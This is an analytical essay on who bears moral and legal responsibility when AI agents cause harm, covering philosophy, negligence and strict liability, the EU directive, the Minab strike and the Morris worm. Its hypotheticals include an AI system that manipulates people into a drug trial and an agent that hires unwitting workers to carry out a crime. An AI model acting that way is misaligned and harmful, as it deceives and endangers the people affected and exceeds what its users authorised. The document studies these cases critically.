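The argument is a useful reminder that people start the process, but we can't use it to decide which of them to blame. The developer starts the training, the operator starts the service and the user starts each task. One program can also start another, or run on a timer that someone set years ago. If responsibility always fell on the last person to press a button, a factory owner could avoid it by paying someone who knew nothing about the factory's robots to press it. We also need to know what each person should have known and whether they could have refused.

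Technology and Society argues that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to deploy machines without knowing how they would behave, not because the machines are complex. This is close to the predictability principle, but it applies to everyone who approved the decision as well as to the person who carried it out.

### Taking responsibility for a machine

Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what someone or something else does. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for it, even if she supervised him properly. In 2022 the philosopher Trystan Goetze argued that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they create, and should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause even when they are not to blame.

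Others give this role to the owner. Technology and Society quotes an earlier proposal by Mamdani and Pitt that an owner should take responsibility for everything an agent might do on the owner's behalf. In the gas leak case, the developer would answer to the tenant under Goetze's view, while the housing association would under this proposal. Both could answer to the tenant, but the tenant will be better off if they agree beforehand who will respond first.

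Vicarious responsibility gives the injured person someone to turn to and whoever accepts it a reason to check the system. However, a careful developer and a reckless one would both be answerable to the tenant, so we would still have to ask whether either had done wrong.

Meaningful human control is a proposal for how to set up a system and the people involved with it before any harm occurs. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. First, the system has to respond to the reasons that matter to people, so the repairs agent should treat a possible gas leak as more urgent than a dirty oven. Second, at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

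Calderonio worries that trying to keep control over machines may sacrifice the benefits of automation. But these conditions don't require a person to approve every step, though they rule out having someone approve whatever appears on a screen without understanding how it got there.

### Can responsibility always be divided?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem about groups of people and AI agents who influence one another. In their mathematical model, each member of the group gets a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, from 0 to 1, and AI agents can have shares too. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

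1. Attributability: members can have a share only if their actions made a difference to the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share can't be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what that member knew and did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach a set minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

These axioms can conflict when the group contains a feedback loop. For example, a physician reviews an AI system's recommendation, and the system then adjusts to the physician's response. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how far the agent acts outside human approval, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result, and n the number of people and AI agents in the loop. The proof is then:

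1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can have shares.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ).
4. By completeness, they must add up to 1.
5. This is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the case whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

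In one example, traders and AI trading agents form a loop of three, and Λ is 0.7. Each member's share can be at most 0.3, so the shares total at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits can't fix this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The foreseeability bound is the easiest axiom to reject. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The probability of death is about 1/6, so if the stranger dies, the axiom limits the shooter's share of responsibility to 1/6. But the shooter is fully to blame, because a one-in-six chance of killing someone was more than enough reason not to fire.

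One could also reject completeness, since nobody is to blame for a true accident and under Rule 2 responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that a lower total would only move the threshold. If the shares had to add up to 0.5, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. But if no total is required, the shares cannot fall short of it. Strangely, requiring a total also makes responsibility easier to assign as members are added, since the threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten, whereas the problem of many hands is that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people are involved.

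A third option is to reject attributability, which removes the conflict by making it enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga associate this approach with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. A hospital can apologise and change its procedures as a body, though this may let individual staff avoid responsibility. Rejecting non-vacuity is unnecessary because the other conditions contradict each other without it.

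Two steps of the proof are also doubtful when applied to real systems. Step 1 concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, but whoever trained the agents will usually have affected what they do. An agent with independent beliefs can also be predictable. If tests show that the repairs agent misses nine gas leaks out of ten, the housing association can predict the next miss with 90% confidence without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga found that 3,000 simulated groups behaved as the theorem predicts, but they note that this only tests whether the model is consistent.

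The theorem highlights an assumption about who can be responsible. In the hospital example, one physician and two AI agents form a loop with a Λ of 0.175, so the three can easily share all the responsibility. But if machines can't be responsible, as many philosophers think, the physician can bear at most 82.5% of it, leaving at least 17.5% unassigned even though the agents are well below the threshold.

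### Whom do people blame?

Many people are willing to blame a machine, regardless of what philosophers say. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two online experiments about bail with US residents, one with 200 participants and the other with 194, after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each participant read descriptions of eight defendants, based on real cases from Broward County, Florida, including whether each defendant later committed another crime. A human judge handled four of the cases and an AI program handled the other four, as an adviser in the first experiment and as the decision-maker in the second.

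Participants rated statements about different kinds of responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They thought the task of protecting defendants' rights or preventing new crimes belonged more to humans than to AI programs, by at least 0.2 points on average. But they blamed the two about equally, and gave them similar ratings for having caused the outcome and for owing compensation to the people harmed. They praised human decision-makers more than AI ones.

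Participants gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings, for humans and AI alike, so the similar ratings don't mean that they were eager to blame the program. They agreed most strongly that the judge or program should justify its decision.

The samples were younger and more liberal than the US population. More importantly, the statements were only about the adviser or decision-maker, not the program's developer or the court that chose to use it. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who blame a program blame the humans behind it any less. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a more recent study by Noh, in which members of the public spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. Noh also found that people often treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious.

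### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they killed 156 people, including 120 children. He notes that several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed US involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

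The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The site therefore entered Maven, Palantir's software for managing targets and operations, with its old military label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

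US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Some of its staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had also made cuts of about 90% to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. This left Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

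Palantir told the newspaper that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that he didn't know what part Claude or any other AI had played. He called the strike terrible but said it had not violated Anthropic's policies, and he believed that a human had made the final decision.

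None of these accounts describes the software doing anything its makers could not have predicted. The known failures were mostly human and foreseeable. Anyone who orders more than 1,000 strikes in a day while cutting the staff who check for civilians can expect some mistakes to get through. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence.

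Palantir's answer describes how the contract divided the work, but Rule 2 would also make the company answerable for mistakes it could reasonably foresee. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that staff who use such tools often expect things the contract doesn't include. If Palantir knew this, it should have made clear what Maven did not check. The company has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence. This shows that such a check was possible, but it doesn't prove that the company had reason before the strike to think one was needed.

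Amodei's point about the final decision is weaker than it sounds. If the people approving targets believed that Maven had checked the intelligence, they misunderstood what it could do and were relying on a check that nobody had made. Meaningful human control requires at least one person who understands what the system can do. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, said that operators have very little time to review each target. Anthropic had refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons, but requiring a human in the process doesn't ensure that the human has the time or information to catch an error.

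Nobody can use the accountability theorem as an excuse here. In the officials' account, information went from the database through Maven to human reviewers, with no sign of the feedback loop that the theorem requires. The main obstacle to assigning responsibility is that the public still doesn't know what Claude did, if anything, whether any AI tool made the school seem a more important target, or what the people who approved the strike saw.

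Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised in March to share the truth once investigators had found it. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require it to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days can't start while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

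## What does the law say about harm that nobody foresaw?

Under the law of negligence, people usually have to pay for an accident only if they were careless and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Courts often ask only whether someone could have foreseen that kind of harm, so a program's unpredictability is a weaker defence than it seems. Under strict liability, which applies to some dangerous activities and defective products, people have to pay even if they were careful. Much of the legal debate about AI is over how far to extend strict liability.

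### A stove that turns on at night

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls the devices in someone's home. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, which sets fire to something nearby. The resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If the resident sues the developer for negligence in the United States, foreseeability matters at three stages.

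| Stage | Who decides | General question | In the stove case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Usually the judge | Did the developer have to take care to protect people like the resident? | Could it foresee that its agent might injure people at home? |
| Breach | Usually the jury | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Should it have added a lock that keeps the stove off when nobody is in the kitchen? |
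| Proximate cause | Usually the jury | Was the injury the kind of harm that made the conduct risky? | Are burns from a fire that kind of harm? |

The developer will describe the accident in detail, perhaps saying that the agent misread a message about an early breakfast, which nobody could have foreseen. The resident will say that an agent with control of a stove started a fire, and that anyone could have foreseen this. Both descriptions are true, so the result may depend on which one the court uses.

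Two British cases from 1963 show how hard it can be to decide whether harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him. He won because anyone could have foreseen that the lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. In *Doughty v Turner*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, and an unexpected reaction threw the liquid over a worker. He lost because his employer could not have foreseen the reaction, although it could have foreseen a splash, which would also have burned him.

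For the stove, even the broad description suggests the lock as a precaution. American courts often judge such precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. Suppose the lock costs $20 per home, and that without it one home in 10,000 will have a fire that does $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50 per home, so the developer should fit the lock. The developer doesn't need to know P exactly, since the lock is worth its cost if P is above 1 in 25,000.

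Luck affects the damages but not the finding of negligence. In an example Abungu borrows, two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent, but the one who kills two teenagers will owe far more than the one who hits a mailbox.

American states differ most over duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package. The fireworks inside exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to her. Judge William Andrews thought instead that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that foreseeability matters only when a jury decides how far liability should extend. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty stage, but most states still consider it there. In a state that looks closely at the facts, such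 as New York, a judge might dismiss the stove case before a jury hears it.

### Can developers use unpredictability as an excuse?

Abungu thinks it would be unfair to dismiss the case for that reason, because developers chose to make their agents unpredictable. His argument is:

1. Engineers decide which features of a problem to specify and which to leave out.
2. Developers of AI agents leave out the rules the agent will follow, and let training find whatever works best.
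3. They could use simpler models that people can understand, but they prefer complex ones because these are more accurate and can do more.
4. So an agent's unpredictability results from the developers' choices.
5. People should not escape liability because of an unpredictability they chose to create.
6. So courts should make foreseeability easier to prove when an agent injures someone.

Step 3 makes the choice sound easier than it is. A bank could replace a complex lending model with a short list of rules and perhaps lose little accuracy, but nobody knows how to write such a list for running a household. For a general agent, the choice is often between an unpredictable agent and no agent. This doesn't defeat the argument, since developers can still choose not to release one. But releasing one may have been reasonable, because the agent may do a lot of good.

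Abungu allows for this by leaving the question of reasonable care to the jury. His proposal has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the existing rules where they already give injured people a fair chance.
2. At the duty stage, courts should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.
3. Juries should still examine the facts when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

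Abungu's proposal covers only claims against developers, and only for agents at the top two levels of the autonomy scale from Mitchell and her co-authors. It excludes purely financial losses. In his other example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have foreseen this particular error. Under the proposal, the family could take the case to a jury.

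The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage, because people can't take precautions against dangers they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages. He is right, but this limits how much the proposal would help. The family would still have to show what the developer did wrong, and the developer could answer that it had tested the agent as thoroughly as anyone in the industry. Abungu points out that courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. Even so, the family would need an expert to explain what the developer should have done instead.

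### Can it be negligent just to run the program?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that negligence law can handle unpredictable programs without much change. An operator who knows that an agent makes mistakes takes a risk by relying on it, and courts have long held people liable for taking unreasonable risks. If nobody can supervise the agent closely, the court can ask whether using it at all was reasonable. In this way, negligence law resembles the predictability principle, which also applies to the decision to start the program.

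Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that courts will go this far. If he runs someone over in his SUV, he says, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed the usual safety procedures but not whether it should have trained or released the model. A developer could then escape liability even if it knew the usual procedures were likely to fail.

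Herbosch's approach seems easier to apply to operators than to developers. A court can compare a hospital that uses a scheduling agent with one that employs a person to do the scheduling. A jury would find it much harder to decide whether the world would be better off without a general model that millions of people use for different things.

Herbosch's argument also depends on current AI systems being "weak", meaning that they do specific tasks and so cause recognisable kinds of harm. A program that reads medical scans may miss a tumour, and a driverless car may crash. He accepts that more general systems could cause kinds of harm that nobody can foresee. By December 2026 this seriously limited his argument, because the same agent might handle a company's email, write its software and pay its bills. Its developer can still foresee broad kinds of harm, such as lost data or stolen money, but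 a list of harms that covers everything the agent might do is too vague to suggest many precautions.

### Paying for the harm

If you keep a pet tiger and it bites a neighbour, you have to pay for the injury even if you had a strong cage and a good lock. The same is true if you blast rock with dynamite and a piece hits someone. American courts impose strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks that developing the most advanced AI systems meets this test, because developers don't understand these systems well enough to make them safe by being careful.

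Foreseeability still limits strict liability. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability after blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm and they killed their young. The court reasoned that this harm was different from the ones that lead people to regard blasting as dangerous, such as thrown debris or shaken buildings. A company strictly liable for its AI system might therefore not have to pay for a harm unlike the ones that made the system seem dangerous.

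Strict liability, unlike a ban, lets people run a risky program as long as they pay for the harm. Suppose running a program is worth £10 million to its operator. If the operator expects £4 million of harm, it can run the program, pay the victims and still gain £6 million. If the operator expects £12 million of harm, it will do better to leave the program off. A ban would stop the program in both cases. Strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity as well as to do it more carefully (Shavell, 2018).

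*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2024) criticises the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. The requirement exempts hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas, however dangerous they are. It would also have odd results for AI. Few companies train the most advanced models but many use them, so developers might be strictly liable while operators were not. Strict liability might even stop applying to a new kind of AI agent because it had become popular.

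Being willing to pay for the harm a program causes doesn't always make it right to run it. Nobody may burn down a stranger's house just because they can afford to replace it, and no payment can compensate someone who has died. Strict liability also doesn't deter an operator who wrongly believes that a program is harmless.

The threat of having to pay is also too weak when a company could do far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a program is worth £50 million to a company whose total assets are worth £1 billion, and has a 1% chance of doing £100 billion of harm. The expected harm is £1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only £10 million, and it still profits on average by running the program.

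Weil's solution is to make companies pay extra after near misses. He imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk that a similar system could have caused a catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, these payments could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times too large for anyone to insure, but only ten times too large if there are ten. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil accepts that if catastrophes are likely to come without warning, governments may have to approve systems before companies release them.

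### The case against wider liability

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful inventions. Weil replies that it would slow developers down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when they ought to slow down. But this assumes that developers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a medical program would do £10 million of good and £4 million of harm, but its developer could earn only £3 million from it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose £1 million by releasing the program, so it would not be released, even though the public would gain £6 million overall.

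In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) raises this problem for systems that improve with use, such as driverless cars. Early customers pay for their rides, but people who avoid accidents years later because the cars have improved pay nothing for the improvement. He thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk. A government could do this by compensating some of the accident victims.

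Herbosch also thinks that users should be liable if they understand a system's limits and ignore them. If a doctor treats a patient based only on a chatbot's analysis, he thinks it would be unreasonable to make the developer pay for everything. But he would extend strict liability in one way, by treating bad training data like a faulty part in a car. He and Weil disagree mainly about whether developers should pay when nobody can point to a fault in the product.

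*Litigating Catastrophe* argues that under some conditions lawsuits make catastrophes more likely. For example, a company might avoid investigating a dangerous fault if the findings could help someone sue it, just as Toyota's workers hid mistakes when they feared punishment. The paper recommends that courts remove some liabilities as well as add new ones.

Lawsuits would also leave some harms uncovered. Weil points out that nobody could sue over an AI system that spread false information before an election, because the harm would fall on the public as a whole. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three researchers who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI. Weil's case for tort law is strongest for harms large enough to matter to a company but small enough for it to pay for.

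### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon make it easier to sue over software. It replaces product liability rules from 1985. It originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. The old rules still applied as of 5 December, and they will continue to apply to products already on the market.

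Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become a “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the Internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they do have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Courts can presume either of these in some cases, such as when the company fails to disclose evidence. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help an airline that lost money because of an update like CrowdStrike's.

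A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. This makes it harder for a developer to blame an accident on something the program learned later.

The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, which lawyers call the development risks defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, not just its own, was not enough to reveal the defect. CrowdStrike could not have used this defence, because an ordinary test would have revealed the fault in its file. A company that accidentally made a coding assistant hostile by fine-tuning it in 2024 would have a better case, since the effect still surprised experts in 2025.

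The defence also depends on what people could discover while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this control continues as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that still updates its assistant therefore can't rely on what experts knew when the assistant was first released. Countries may also restrict the defence, but only under strict conditions.

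The directive will work better in some countries than in others at first, because each country has to write it into national law. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had made significant progress and Spain was at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December.

The European Union also considered a separate directive that would have helped victims prove that a company's fault had caused their injury, but it withdrew the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October that strict product liability cover software and AI, but this is not yet law.

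Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about foreseeability and causation. The developer of the stove agent therefore can't argue that the agent was responsible instead of the company, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the fire, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

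A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

In the United States, the best-known ruling on whether AI is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in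 January 2026, before a jury decided either question.

### The Morris worm

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of a computer worm he had written. His case, *United States v. Morris*, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1991, became an early test of whether someone can be guilty of a computer crime without intending the damage.

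Morris wanted to show that computer networks were badly protected. His worm could enter a computer in four ways, including through errors in two common programs and by guessing passwords. He designed it to use little computer time so that nobody would notice it. He knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and copy itself only if it found none.

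But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them always answer yes, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He expected the extra copies to do little harm, because turning off a computer would delete them, and people usually did this every week or two.

This would have worked if each copy had received fewer than seven yes answers before someone turned its computer off. Each copy would then have made less than one extra copy on average, and the number of copies would have stopped growing. But Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would ask. If each copy received one yes an hour, for example, the number of copies would grow by a seventh every hour and double about every five hours, so turning the computers off once a week would be far too late to stop the growth.

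According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), Morris released the worm at about 8:30 p.m. on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Computers crashed or stopped responding at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each place between $200 and more than $53,000.

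A jury convicted Morris under a law against intentionally accessing certain computers without permission and causing at least $1,000 of loss. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access.

The court disagreed and concluded that Morris had to intend only the access, because Congress had changed the law's wording in 1986. The earlier version stated the required state of mind before both the access and the damage, while the new version stated it only before the access. Morris also argued that he had permission to use some computers on the network, but the court held that this did not allow him to break into others.

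The ruling doesn't mean that people commit a crime whenever their programs do unexpected damage. Morris had intentionally done something the law forbade, and the damage made it more serious. Someone who loses control of a program on their own computer may not have intentionally done anything illegal.

The court's account also makes Morris harder to excuse morally than a brief summary of the case does. He foresaw the kind of harm that occurred, since he had built the check to prevent it, and was wrong only about the numbers. He had also made the worm hard for others to find and stop. He did not want the crashes, but he had weakened the safeguards against them so that the worm would survive.

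### When an agent commits a crime

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to do harm or a willingness to take a risk one knows is unreasonable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers what happens if an AI agent hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. For example, an agent told to recover a debt might pay one person to copy a key and another to collect a parcel from the debtor's house. The people it hires may think they are doing ordinary jobs, and the user may have wanted only to recover the money legally. The law doesn't treat the agent as having a mind, so perhaps nobody is guilty.

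The paper proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and punishing people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. It would also make developers strictly liable for offences involving public harm and risks to society as a whole. Punishing people who bypass safeguards is fairly easy to defend, since they chose to do it. Strict criminal liability is much harder to justify than strict liability to pay compensation. If a careful person's agent does harm, it may be fair to make that person bear the cost instead of the victim, but not to treat them as a criminal. It would be better to punish users who knew that an agent might break the law and unreasonably ignored the danger.

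Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that, since 30 September 2026, it has been a crime in Italy to leave out mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if this endangers life or safety. Guilt doesn't depend on what an agent does, so a person can be guilty before anyone gets hurt, as a drunk driver can. The law may have little effect at first, because the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.
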